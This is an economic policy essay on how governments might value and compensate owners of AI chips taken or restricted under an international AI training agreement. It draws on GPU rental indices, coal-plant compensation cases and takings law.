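A year later, rents had risen. On 21 November 2026, the page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, which also lists the company's chip indices, showed the H100 at $3.10 an hour, up 48%, and the A100 at $1.64, up 21%. The margin in December 2025 was probably also larger than Princeton CITP thought. Zeoli puts the cash cost of power and space for an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, less than a third of the $1.35 rent at the time, though this leaves out staff and financing.

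Chips have resold for more than a six-year depreciation schedule would imply. In September 2026 Silicon Data reported on X that the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, was reselling at 158% of its launch price after about a year. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds that the H100 had lost less than half its price in four years and that the A100 still sold for 25% of its original price after more than six. A six-year schedule would put the H100 at 33% of its original price after four years and the A100 at zero after six.

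CoreWeave has leased out some A100s into 2029, nine years after the model's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, also said that older chips now rent for as much as they did years ago, or more. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the A100's price history. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, and Zeoli found A100s renting for $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, a fall of about 18% a year. So chips do lose value over a long enough period, but not on a predictable schedule.

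The Princeton argument failed in 2026 mostly because owners could not get enough new chips to replace the old ones. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. MPAK points out that Nvidia now sells mainly complete servers costing millions of dollars, which pushes smaller buyers towards older cards. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* describes another source of demand. Customers can run downloadable models on rented hardware, often for much less than a closed model would cost them, and this work can keep older chips busy. The Princeton argument could still prove right if new chips became plentiful.

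### Why the price indices disagree

A government that wanted to use market value would first have to choose a market. Three companies publish well-known rental indices for the B200, and their recent readings differ a lot:

| Index | Earlier price per hour | Latest price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | $5.93 (10 October) | $6.94 (21 November) | +17% |
| SemiAnalysis | $5.52 (three months before) | $6.62 (early December) | +20% |
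| Ornn | $6.38 (three months before) | $8.92 (early December) | +40% |

The October figure comes from IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a guide updated that month. The SemiAnalysis and Ornn figures come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. All three indices rose, but Ornn's latest price is about a third higher than SemiAnalysis's.

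Part of the trouble is that chip rentals have no central exchange. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that owners and customers negotiate rentals privately and rarely publish the terms. Each index therefore relies on whatever prices its publisher can find, whether from advertised rates, surveys or completed deals. Rates also vary, since renting a chip for an afternoon usually costs more per hour than renting it for a year, and the largest clouds charge more than small specialist ones.

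The publishers also clean their data differently. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. If a source stops reporting, the index reuses that source's last price for a limited time. For the H100 alone, SemiAnalysis combines these prices with survey data. Such rules protect an index from errors and manipulation but could make it slow to register a real crash.

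Evidence on resale prices is even thinner. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports that most published figures for used chips are asking prices or indicative ranges. One refurbished version of the A100 costs about $7,800 from a specialist dealer, while a Reddit commenter reported the same card selling for $2,000 to $4,000. Barkr, which publishes its own resale index, finds that resale prices have been steadier than rents and have not followed them. If that is right, it isn't safe to estimate purchase prices from a rental index by assuming that the two move together.

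### What 100,000 chips are worth

Suppose a company bought 100,000 B200s a year ago for $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total, and the government now takes them. The company could reasonably put any of these values on them:

| Basis of payment | Per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Book value, three-year schedule | $26,667 | $2.67 billion |
| Book value, six-year schedule | $33,333 | $3.33 billion |
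| Market value at 158% of purchase price | $63,200 | $6.32 billion |

Burry and the technology companies are in effect arguing about the difference of about $670 million between the first two rows. A government that picked the right depreciation schedule would settle only that difference, and not the much larger one of nearly $3 billion between the six-year book value and the market value.

However, $6.32 billion is probably too high for a real fleet. It implies a price of $63,200 for a used B200, while IntuitionLabs put the price of a new one at $30,000 to $50,000 in October 2026. Used chips can cost more than new ones when buyers will pay extra for immediate delivery. But IntuitionLabs also notes that Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips, so any "launch price" is an estimate, and Silicon Data may have started from one well below $40,000. At 158% of $30,000, a used chip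 would cost $47,400 and the fleet would be worth $4.74 billion, which is still well above either book value.

Existing contracts reduce the figure further. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the five-year deals on file pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price for the same capacity. An owner who has promised its chips to a customer until 2030 at a low rent can't collect today's high rents, and couldn't get the 158% resale price unless the customer agreed to leave. The resale price is therefore a fair measure only for chips the owner is free to sell.

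### What could reverse the rise

The market value of this fleet would fall below its six-year book value if the resale price dropped by 47%, from 158% of the purchase price to 83%. A drop that large is plausible. According to Zeoli, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 a year later and $3.60 by early 2025, a fall of at least 55% in about 18 months. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 before prices began to recover.

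The market showed signs of turning again in late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic returned some chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need.

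The index publishers see little sign of this so far. Сизов quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw a single small dip when the United States restricted remote access for Chinese customers. He also quotes Silicon Data's head of research, who saw no effect on demand. Both could be right about their data and still miss a downturn that has started in private negotiations.

A bigger worry is that customers are paying less for AI output. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Silicon Data's average price fell from 79 cents to 65 cents per million tokens in the week to 21 November. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the year's fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage has surged, but spending has slowed sharply. If AI companies pay more for each hour of chip time and collect less for each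 token, they need large efficiency gains to cover the gap. Without those gains, either token prices will recover or chip rents will fall.

Governments can change chip prices themselves. In June 2026, five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a customs freeze and a crackdown on smuggling (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). An international agreement that limited chip production could similarly enrich anyone who already owned chips and could still use them legally. A ban on large training runs would probably lower prices, because it would free many chips for inference. Either measure would affect the price that the government had promised to pay.

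### Notice as a form of payment

A government can also compensate owners by giving them time to keep operating. The Netherlands passed its coal ban in December 2019 but let its newest coal plants, which had opened only four or five years earlier, burn coal until the end of 2029. Their owners received no money for the years after that.

Two of them, the German utilities RWE and Uniper, sued the Dutch state, arguing that the ban violated their right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The District Court of The Hague rejected their claims in November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found this lawful and proportionate. The companies could have foreseen that the government would act to cut emissions, they had about ten years to adapt and recover some of their investment, and they could still run the plants on other fuels. This was a first-instance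 judgment, open to appeal, so it is weaker authority than a ruling by the country's highest court.

The Dutch government treated an older plant differently. It had planned to give Hemweg 8 in Amsterdam until the end of 2024, but brought the deadline forward to the end of 2019. Because it had shortened the notice, it had to pay the owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million.

The Dutch deadline of ten years is about a quarter of a coal plant's life, but it is longer than the whole working life of the P100 or the V100. Chip owners given the same deadline would lose almost nothing on the hardware they already had. The government would also gain almost nothing from restricting that hardware, because by the time the ban took effect it would apply only to newer chips.

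A quarter of a six-year accounting life would be 18 months, which looks like a fairer translation. It is generous if the chip is new, because chips earn most of their money early. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, toward a six-year total of about $101,000. The owner would have recovered the purchase price in about 17 months. On the same assumptions about use and running costs, a B200 rented at Silicon Data's November price would bring in about $40,000 in a year. A B200 uses more power than an H100, and an owner on a five-year contract would earn much less. Even so, for many owners a year or two of notice would be worth more than a payment equal to the chip's book value.

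The government can't wait that long. A climate policy can still work if a few plants emit for ten more years and then stop. But a large cluster could pass the draft agreement's training limit within hours, so 18 months of unrestricted use would defeat the purpose. Even the draft's 120-day deadline, which would be worth about $13,000 per B200 to the owner at November rents, would leave time for a great deal of training.

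The court's point about other fuels could carry over to chips. A chip owner who is barred from large training runs but may sell inference for the rest of the chip's life is in a similar position to a plant owner who may burn biomass. The chip owner is probably better off, since switching a chip to inference is far easier than converting a boiler. A government could therefore restrict dangerous uses immediately and allow continued permitted use instead of giving advance notice. This works only while inference stays legal and customers want enough of it. If inspectors order the chips shut off, the owner gets neither advance notice nor continued use, and should receive cash for the same reason Vattenfall did.

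### A dispute can outlive the chip

The Dutch case took almost three years to reach a first judgment, and the dispute over Germany's nuclear phase-out lasted about a decade. The Dutch owners could keep generating electricity during their case. A chip owner who had already surrendered its hardware would earn nothing from it during the dispute, and any chips it won back after ten years would be obsolete.

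A court would therefore have to award money, and the amount would depend heavily on the valuation date it chose. Zeoli reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a valuation based on a chip's earning power could have been 38% higher after a five-month delay. If the court valued the chips as of the date of its judgment, and judgment came ten years later, they would be nearly worthless and the government would profit from its own delay.

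The sensible valuation date is the day the owner loses the chips or the right to use them, but the valuation should exclude any price change the agreement itself caused. Courts commonly make the same adjustment when they value land taken for a public project. For chips, that means using market conditions from before the agreement became public, since traders would react to a leak within hours. An average over several weeks or months would be harder to manipulate than a single day's price, but it would lag behind a moving market. If Ornn's B200 price had risen steadily over the three months to December 2026, the average would have been about 14% below the latest reading.

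If a court awarded $6.32 billion and the government paid ten years late, compound interest at 4% would raise the bill to about $9.35 billion. Simple interest at the same rate would raise it to $8.85 billion, so whether the statute provides for compound or simple interest could make a difference of about $500 million to this owner. Neither sum would fully make up for the delay if the owner had wanted to buy permitted hardware or repay a loan in the meantime, and a small cloud company might not survive long enough to collect it.

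An interim payment would help far more. Under US law, when the federal government takes land quickly, it can deposit its own estimate of the value with a court, and the owner can usually draw on the money while arguing for more. That procedure covers land, so using it for chips would require new legislation. In the example above, the government could pay the three-year book value of $2.67 billion at once and leave the remaining $3.65 billion in dispute. Setting the first payment low makes it less likely that the government will have to recover money from an owner who has already spent it.

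Book value is useful as a quick first payment because nobody has to wait for an expert to calculate it. As a final price, it would let owners sell only when it suited them. If the government offered the book value of $33,333 for every year-old B200 and the market price was $47,400, owners would keep their chips or sue. If the market price then fell to $20,000, they would all want to sell, and the government would pay $13,333 too much for each chip. A law could avoid this by fixing the valuation method in advance but not the price. It would specify which indices to use, over what period, and how to adjust for the chip's model, condition and existing contracts. Under that rule, some owners would receive less than book value if a glut pushed prices down before inspectors arrived.

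## How can a chip be valued when AI revenue is uncertain?

A law can set the valuation method in advance, but someone still has to supply the numbers. No ready market exists for 100,000 used chips sold at once, so a government would probably have to value the largest fleets by estimating what the chips would have earned.

Even power plants can be hard to value, although people have bought electricity for more than a century and will go on buying it. When Germany agreed to pay two companies to close their lignite plants, it needed almost five years to get both payments approved. The main dispute was over how much profit the plants would have made.

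### Germany's lignite payments

In 2020 Germany set compensation for closing lignite (brown coal) plants at €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, a company in eastern Germany. The think tank FÖS (2020) complained that the public could not tell which losses this money was for. It cited the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, which had calculated that a rule-based payment to RWE would be between €1.66 billion and €2.66 billion, and that LEAG's lump sum wasn't justified at all.

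EU law limits what governments may give to companies, so Germany had to convince the European Commission that it was not overpaying the plants' owners. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the decision that opened the investigation, describes how Germany estimated the profits lost by closing early. Consultants first simulated the European electricity market up to 2040 to get hourly prices. They then simulated whether each plant would run in each hour and added up its lost profits. Finally, they discounted those profits by 7.5% a year, because later and less certain money is worth less today.

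On these figures, RWE would lose €1.525 billion and LEAG €1.291 billion. Germany planned to spread the payments over 15 years, which reduced their present value to €1.337 billion for RWE and €565 million for LEAG. Both companies therefore seemed to be getting less than they would lose.

The European Commission doubted Germany's estimate of the profits the plants would have earned had they stayed open. Germany had assumed that they would run for 48 to 70 years, with the last one closing in 2061. RWE's lost profits exceeded its payment only if its plants ran until 2051. Without the four RWE plants that were due to close after 2030, the lost profits fell to €640 million, less than half the value of the payment. LEAG's estimate relied on coal from two mining areas for which it had no permits. Germany had also claimed 14 years of lost profits for Niederaußem D, an RWE plant from 1968, but could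 not confirm that it met the emission standards due to apply from August 2021. The forecasts of fuel and carbon prices dated from 2018, before a rise in the carbon price that sharply reduced lignite's profits.

### How the two cases ended

During the investigation, the average German wholesale price of electricity rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). Germany then recalculated RWE's losses, counting profits from only eight plants, all due to close by March 2025, for no more than three years after each closure. It replaced long-range forecasts with futures prices, at which traders were already buying and selling electricity and carbon permits for those years.

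The new estimate was €2.2 billion, and the payment was by then worth €1.7 billion. The European Commission refused to count profits for 2026, which lowered the estimate to €2.0 billion. This was still more than the payment, and the Commission approved the deal in December 2023.

RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion even after the company agreed to close three of its largest plants in 2030 instead of 2038, but the loss estimates used to justify it changed. In the first estimate, all the RWE plants due to close by 2030 would lose €640 million over several decades. In the second, just eight of them would lose €2.2 billion within a few years. The two estimates use different methods and dates, but most of the increase must have come from the energy crisis, so a careful forecast made in 2020 would have been badly wrong.

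LEAG's plants close between 2028 and 2038, too late for today's futures prices to be of much use. Germany and LEAG therefore agreed to calculate the lost profits after each closure. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), the amended contract with LEAG, provides for €91.5 million a year from 2025 to 2029. From 2029, further payments depend on a formula that can be simplified to:

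payment = (power price + side income − fuel, carbon and fixed costs) × capacity × profitable hours

The Bundesnetzagentur will take the power and carbon prices from the previous year's futures trading. It will apply the formula to each plant for up to five years after closure, but will stop if the result is zero or less two years in a row. If LEAG chooses to close a plant early, it gets nothing under the formula for that plant. Total payments to LEAG can't exceed €1.75 billion.

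The European Commission approved this version in November 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the first stage covers the fixed costs of closing early, such as restoring the mines and supporting workers, and only the second covers lost profits. Running the formula should be cheap. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025) puts the cost at four extra staff and about €600,000 a year, plus €800,000 for outside experts at the start.

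Power-plant revenue was also uncertain, so the difference from chips is one of degree. German electricity prices rose nearly eightfold in two years. H100 rents fell by about three-quarters between their peak and late 2025, according to figures from the consultancy BCG. Germany's advantage was a busy futures market, where plant owners could sell their electricity up to three years ahead. Futures contracts for chip rents are only beginning to appear.

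A chip's short life makes it easier to value. The European Commission was much more satisfied once Germany stopped forecasting earnings beyond three years. That limit leaves out decades of possible earnings for a lignite plant, but it would leave out relatively little for a chip.

### Three ways to value a chip

Valuers use three standard methods. The cost method starts with today's price for an equivalent asset and deducts for age and obsolescence. The market method uses what buyers have recently paid for similar assets. The income method adds up what the asset should earn in each remaining year, after running costs, and discounts those earnings to present value.

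For a chip that its owner rents out, the income method looks like this:

value = sum over each remaining year *t* of 8,760 × (rent × share of hours rented − running cost) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

Suppose a chip will last four more years and customers rent it by the hour, for 80% of the 8,760 hours in each year. Electricity, space and staff cost $1.50 an hour, whether or not anyone is using the chip. The discount rate is 15%, twice what Germany used for lignite.

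At a rent of $6 an hour, the chip earns an average of $4.80 an hour, or $3.30 after running costs. That is about $28,900 a year, which makes the chip worth about $82,500 over four years after discounting. At a rent of $3, it earns only $0.90 an hour after running costs and is worth about $22,500. Halving the rent removes nearly three-quarters of the chip's value because the running costs stay at $1.50 an hour.

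The other assumptions matter too, though less than this:

| Change to the $6 case | Value of the chip |
|---|---|
| None | $82,500 |
| Discount rate of 25% | $68,300 |
| Three years of use left | $66,000 |
| Customers for 60% of hours | $52,500 |
| Rent falls by 25% each year | $48,600 |
| Rent of $3 throughout | $22,500 |

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the first and last rows differ by $6 billion, which is more than Germany agreed to pay RWE and LEAG together. An owner's expert and a government's expert could easily disagree by that much, and both would have respectable reasons.

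Resale prices provide a check on an expert's valuation because buyers are risking their own money. On the assumptions above, a buyer who pays $47,400 for a used B200 would break even at a constant rent of about $4.24 an hour. Silicon Data's index stood at $6.94 in November 2026, so such a buyer presumably expects rents to fall. An expert who puts today's rent into the formula for all four years is therefore more optimistic about rents than the buyer.

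The valuer should also base the share of hours rented on what a competent operator could achieve with the chip. LEAG's formula uses each plant's own record from its last three years, which works well for a plant that runs whenever it can make money, but many companies keep chips idle on purpose in case they need them later. BCG cites an estimate that some companies use their chips as little as 5% of the time. If the valuer used that figure, even a chip that could rent for $6 would appear worthless, because it must be rented 25% of the time to cover its running costs.

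### What AI revenue can and can't tell a valuer

Rents ultimately depend on what people will pay for AI, and the evidence for this changes from month to month. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the true figure was about $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The higher figure had apparently counted sales through partners in full. AI stocks fell on the news (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026).

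At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, 20% less than OpenAI had hoped, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. The headline *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown to the company's latest model. So a valuer extrapolating the trend in September would have reached a very different valuation from one doing so in December.

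Annualised revenue is also partly a forecast. Landymore explains that OpenAI adds its subscription income over a month or a quarter to a projection of customers' usage over a year. That may be reasonable for tracking a growing business, but it is a poor basis for a compensation claim because a short surge in usage would count as if it lasted all year.

The chip owner's revenue is separate from the AI company's. A cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI gets its rent whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, as long as OpenAI can pay. That isn't certain. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, so investors are in effect paying part of the rent, and it has reportedly struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Two owners could therefore charge the same rent for the same chip and face very different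 risks, depending on the customer.

The outlook for data centres as a whole is just as hard to predict. BCG projects that the market for AI computing will grow from $360 billion in 2025 to about $2.3 trillion in 2030, or roughly 45% a year. Even if that is right, each chip may not earn more, because the number of chips will grow too. BCG also reports that only 1% of data-centre space is vacant and that customers commit to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. Those figures suggest a severe shortage, but companies that leave most of their chips idle are probably reserving more than they need because they expect one. They could stop quickly if their expectations changed.

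Lenders are cautious for much the same reasons. BCG estimates that data-centre companies could save about $26 billion a year in interest if they and their lenders had a reliable market in future rents and resale values. BCG has an interest in producing large estimates, but this one still shows that the uncertainty already costs owners money. An owner who pays high interest because its income is risky can't reasonably ask a government to value that income as if it were safe.

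### Profits that courts leave out

When forecasts are doubtful, courts usually refuse to count profits that are merely possible. The leading US case is *Olson v. United States* (1934). The government had acquired the right to flood land around the Lake of the Woods, on the Canadian border. The owners wanted payment for the land's value as part of a reservoir that would serve power plants downstream. The Supreme Court refused because no private buyer had a realistic prospect of assembling the thousands of parcels the reservoir needed. Owners can claim for a profitable future use only if they show that it was reasonably probable.

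Applied to chips, this rule would count rent under a signed contract with a solvent customer. It would probably also count a year or two of income from ordinary inference rentals without a contract, if owners of similar chips had no trouble finding customers. It would almost certainly not count a developer's expected profits from a model that it has not yet trained.

However, the market price would still include some speculation, because buyers who hope for a boom may pay more for chips today. Under *Olson*, a court may consider a future use to the extent that it already affects what buyers pay. This seems fair to the owner, who could have sold the chip at that price the day before.

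German law is less generous. The European Commission cited case law under which property protection doesn't cover expected turnover or profits, and owners have no right to recover their investment before the law changes. It concluded in 2021 that a German court would very probably have awarded RWE and LEAG less than they had negotiated. Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* criticises this reasoning for neglecting the risk of losing in court. Germany had just agreed to pay nuclear operators €2.4 billion because the Federal Constitutional Court had found the law that closed their plants, passed ten years earlier, partly unconstitutional. A government may sensibly pay more than the likely award to avoid such a case, and it would have more reason to do so with chips, because the amounts are larger and harder to predict.

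### Price changes that the agreement itself causes

The rule against counting a measure's own effect on prices applies to movable property as well as land. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government requisitioned a steam tug during the Second World War, when tugs were scarce and expensive. The Supreme Court held that the owner couldn't claim the part of the price that came from the government's own urgent need for tugs. The rule also protects owners, since the Court said in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that a valuation must leave out any fall in price caused by the prospect of the taking.

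Germany had to correct for the effect of plant closures on electricity prices when it calculated RWE's compensation. Closing lignite plants reduces the supply of electricity and raises its price, so RWE's plants would have earned slightly less per megawatt-hour if all the lignite plants had stayed open. According to the European Commission, Germany used studies of two nuclear closures to reduce the assumed price by 1.7% for 2023 and 3.2% for 2026.

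An AI agreement could have a much larger effect on prices, in either direction. A training halt would probably lower rents, while a limit on new chips could raise them. Demand could also fall, because customers who expected better models every few months would have to keep using the old ones.

The chip is worth $82,500 at a rent of $6. The same calculation would give $42,500 if the training halt cut the rent to $4, or $122,500 if scarcity raised it to $8. Under the rule, a government that took the chip would owe $82,500 in either case.

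It is hard to know what the rent would have been without an agreement. Before an agreement becomes public, prices may already reflect the chance of one. If traders think an agreement has a 20% chance and would halve the value of chips, the price should already be about 10% too low. If prices then fall by 30% in the month after the announcement, some of that may be due to an unrelated slump, like the one some brokers thought they saw in November 2026. A court can start from the price before the announcement, but it would need an economic model to estimate how prices would have moved afterwards without the agreement. With effects this large, such a model would be much less reliable than one that adjusts power prices by 3%.

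A company that keeps its chips but may no longer train models could earn so much more from inference, because the agreement has made chips scarce, that it ends up richer than before. It could still claim compensation for the loss of training. When a government takes part of a property, US federal courts generally let it deduct from the compensation a special benefit to the remaining part, but not a general benefit that many other owners share. Gains from chip scarcity look like a general benefit, so a compensation law should state that owners must subtract them from their losses.

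### Should profits from banned training count?

Germany compensated RWE for lost profits from burning lignite, the activity the law was meant to end. On that precedent, chip owners should be compensated for lost training income. They bought the chips when training was legal, and the price reflected that. If a government could ban a use and then value the property as if that use had never been allowed, it would rarely owe compensation.

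Critics told the European Commission that the lignite payments contradicted the principle that polluters should pay. That objection is stronger for AI training, because if compensation includes the profits from training, the most money goes to the companies with the most ambitious plans, which the agreement exists to prevent. A company that expected an agreement could announce a larger training programme to claim compensation for it. Countries might refuse to join an agreement that rewarded companies in this way.

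Valuing the chip separately from the business that uses it would settle much of this. Suppose that before the agreement, demand from customers who trained models raised the rent a cloud company could charge from $5 to $6 an hour. On the earlier assumptions, that extra dollar accounts for about $20,000 of the chip's $82,500 value. The company should probably be compensated for that amount, since it charged an ordinary market price and had no special stake in whether a customer trained a dangerous model. The profits a developer hoped to make from the model itself would be far larger, but most of them would fail the *Olson* test anyway, so excluding them outright would make little difference.

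Companies that train models on their own chips should get the same $6 as everyone else. Otherwise, identical chips in the same building would be valued differently depending on how much their owners hoped to earn. Whether the government could avoid paying anything because training is dangerous is a separate legal question.

### Paying without a reliable forecast

A government that doesn't trust any forecast could promise owners at least book value. This floor protects lenders, but it can be far below what the owner loses. RWE would have fully written off 14 of its 16 plants by the time they closed. The other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030, according to the European Commission. That is less than a quarter of the €2.6 billion in compensation RWE negotiated. A chip owner's shortfall would usually be smaller because the chips are newer, but it could still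 be large in a boom.

If payments were linked to a rental index, the government would not have to forecast rents. As with LEAG, it would pay each year what the chip would have earned in that year. The owner of the chip described above would receive $28,900 at an average rent of $6, and $7,900 at $3. Below about $1.88, the owner would receive nothing, because the chip would not have covered its running costs. The owner would still bear the ordinary risks of the business, and the government would avoid paying boom prices for chips that would soon have lost their value.

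Private companies may soon use similar terms. BCG expects long-term contracts for computing power to follow a published index plus an agreed margin, as many oil contracts do. An index that companies already relied on in their own contracts would also be harder for either side to challenge in court. A law would need to name the index and say what happens when it stops covering an old chip. Similarly, LEAG's contract says that if there is no futures price yet for the relevant year, the regulator uses the price for the last available year.

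The biggest weakness of an index is that the agreement would affect it. If a limit on new chips pushed the rent from $6 to $8, the government would have to pay $42,900 a year instead of $28,900 because of a shortage it had caused. LEAG's formula doesn't correct for this, which is tolerable when the effect on prices is a few per cent. For chips, the simplest remedy is to limit how far the rent in the formula can move from its level before the agreement. A limit of 25% either way would keep the rent between $4.50 and $7.50 and the yearly payment between $18,400 and $39,400. This method is crude and would overpay owners if the market collapsed, but it would limit the government's bill and avoid an argument about what would have happened to the AI industry without the agreement.

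Yearly payments suit Amazon or Microsoft better than a small cloud company with a loan to repay. An early payment of book value would help the smaller company, much as Germany agreed to pay LEAG's fixed costs first and leave compensation for uncertain profits until later.

The remaining option is to adjust the compensation later. Under EU guidelines, a government that awards compensation more than three years before a coal plant closes must normally update the calculation with recent figures. Three years is far too long for chips. A review that simply used newer rents would also bring the effects of the agreement back into the valuation. A review would be more useful for correcting mistakes about conditions before the agreement, such as a customer's revenue, the terms of a lease or how many hours the chips were in use. A government that had relied on the $70 billion figure for OpenAI in September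 2026 would have needed such a correction within weeks.

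## Who would be paid, and who would pay?

Even a perfect valuation doesn't settle who should receive the money. Germany had an easy case in RWE, which owned its lignite plants, ran them and sold their electricity, all in the country whose government was paying. A cluster of AI chips can have an owner in one country, lenders in several others and a tenant somewhere else who does most of the computing. Although the use and financing of chips are spread around the world, ownership is very concentrated, so compensation wouldn't necessarily have to come from an international body.

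### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google was the largest owner, mainly because of the TPU chips it designs itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta's at about 10%.

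These are estimates, because the companies rarely say how many chips they buy. Epoch AI starts with total chip sales, estimated from the chipmakers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among them. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The hyperscalers accounted for a little over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025. Their share of the total is higher, at 71%, partly because Epoch AI counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all their in-house chips.

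The share may have fallen since. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final, but Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the three months to January. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, also planned to start selling them to outside buyers. Still, ownership would have to shift enormously to become anything like global. Most of the remainder belongs to Chinese companies and to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which Epoch AI considers the most important owners after the hyperscalers.

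Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, which is a more serious weakness when deciding whom to compensate. It advises against using its figures to work out a company's financial assets. Some of the capacity it credits to a technology company may legally belong to a joint venture or to outside investors, and some is collateral for loans. Epoch AI also doesn't track which country the chips are in.

### Owners, tenants and lenders

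Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all rented from cloud companies. A scheme that paid only chip owners would therefore give almost nothing to two of the companies whose training the agreement is most intended to stop.

The owner, lenders and user of AI chips can all be different parties, as at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it, and SpaceX holds the title. Under a $5 billion loan from 2025, the lenders may take over the cluster if xAI defaults and rent it out until they have recovered their money, according to McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year.

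Zankore, a cloud company in Indonesia, has foreign investors and lenders. Its investors are Ooredoo of Qatar, Nvidia, Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat (Dina, 2026, *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud*). To buy its Nvidia chips, it arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion from Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). The five banks are headquartered in five different countries, all outside Indonesia.

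### How a chip-backed loan works

Borrowers usually set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one set of assets and the associated debts. The company borrows most of the purchase price, buys the chips, rents them out and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The first well-known loan of this kind was a $2.3 billion deal in 2023, in which the investment firm Blackstone lent to CoreWeave based on CoreWeave's contract with Microsoft (杨, in *从CoreWeave到Anthropic，芯片抵押融资正重塑AI债务市场*).

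Lenders look mainly at the customer. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan that relied on a contract with Meta, instead of the about 10% it would have paid on an ordinary bond, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Lenders generally want the project to bring in at least $1.30 for every dollar of interest and principal due, which usually lets it borrow 70% to 80% of the chips' cost.

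Suppose a special-purpose company buys 100,000 B200s for $4 billion and rents them to an AI developer for five years at $2.60 per chip-hour. After running costs of $1.50 per chip-hour, the chips bring in about $960 million a year. If that income must be 1.3 times the loan payments, the company can pay its lenders about $740 million a year. That is enough to repay a five-year loan of $3.1 billion at 6%, which would cover 78% of the purchase price.

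When the company renting the chips doesn't have strong enough credit, a chipmaker can guarantee part of the debt used to buy them. In June 2026 a special-purpose company raised about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that Broadcom guaranteed two senior loans of $6 billion and $24 billion but not the remaining $4.5 billion, so investors demanded 8.5% interest on that part. The company's effective owner, a unit of the investment firm Apollo, put in $800 million, or about 2% of the money, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

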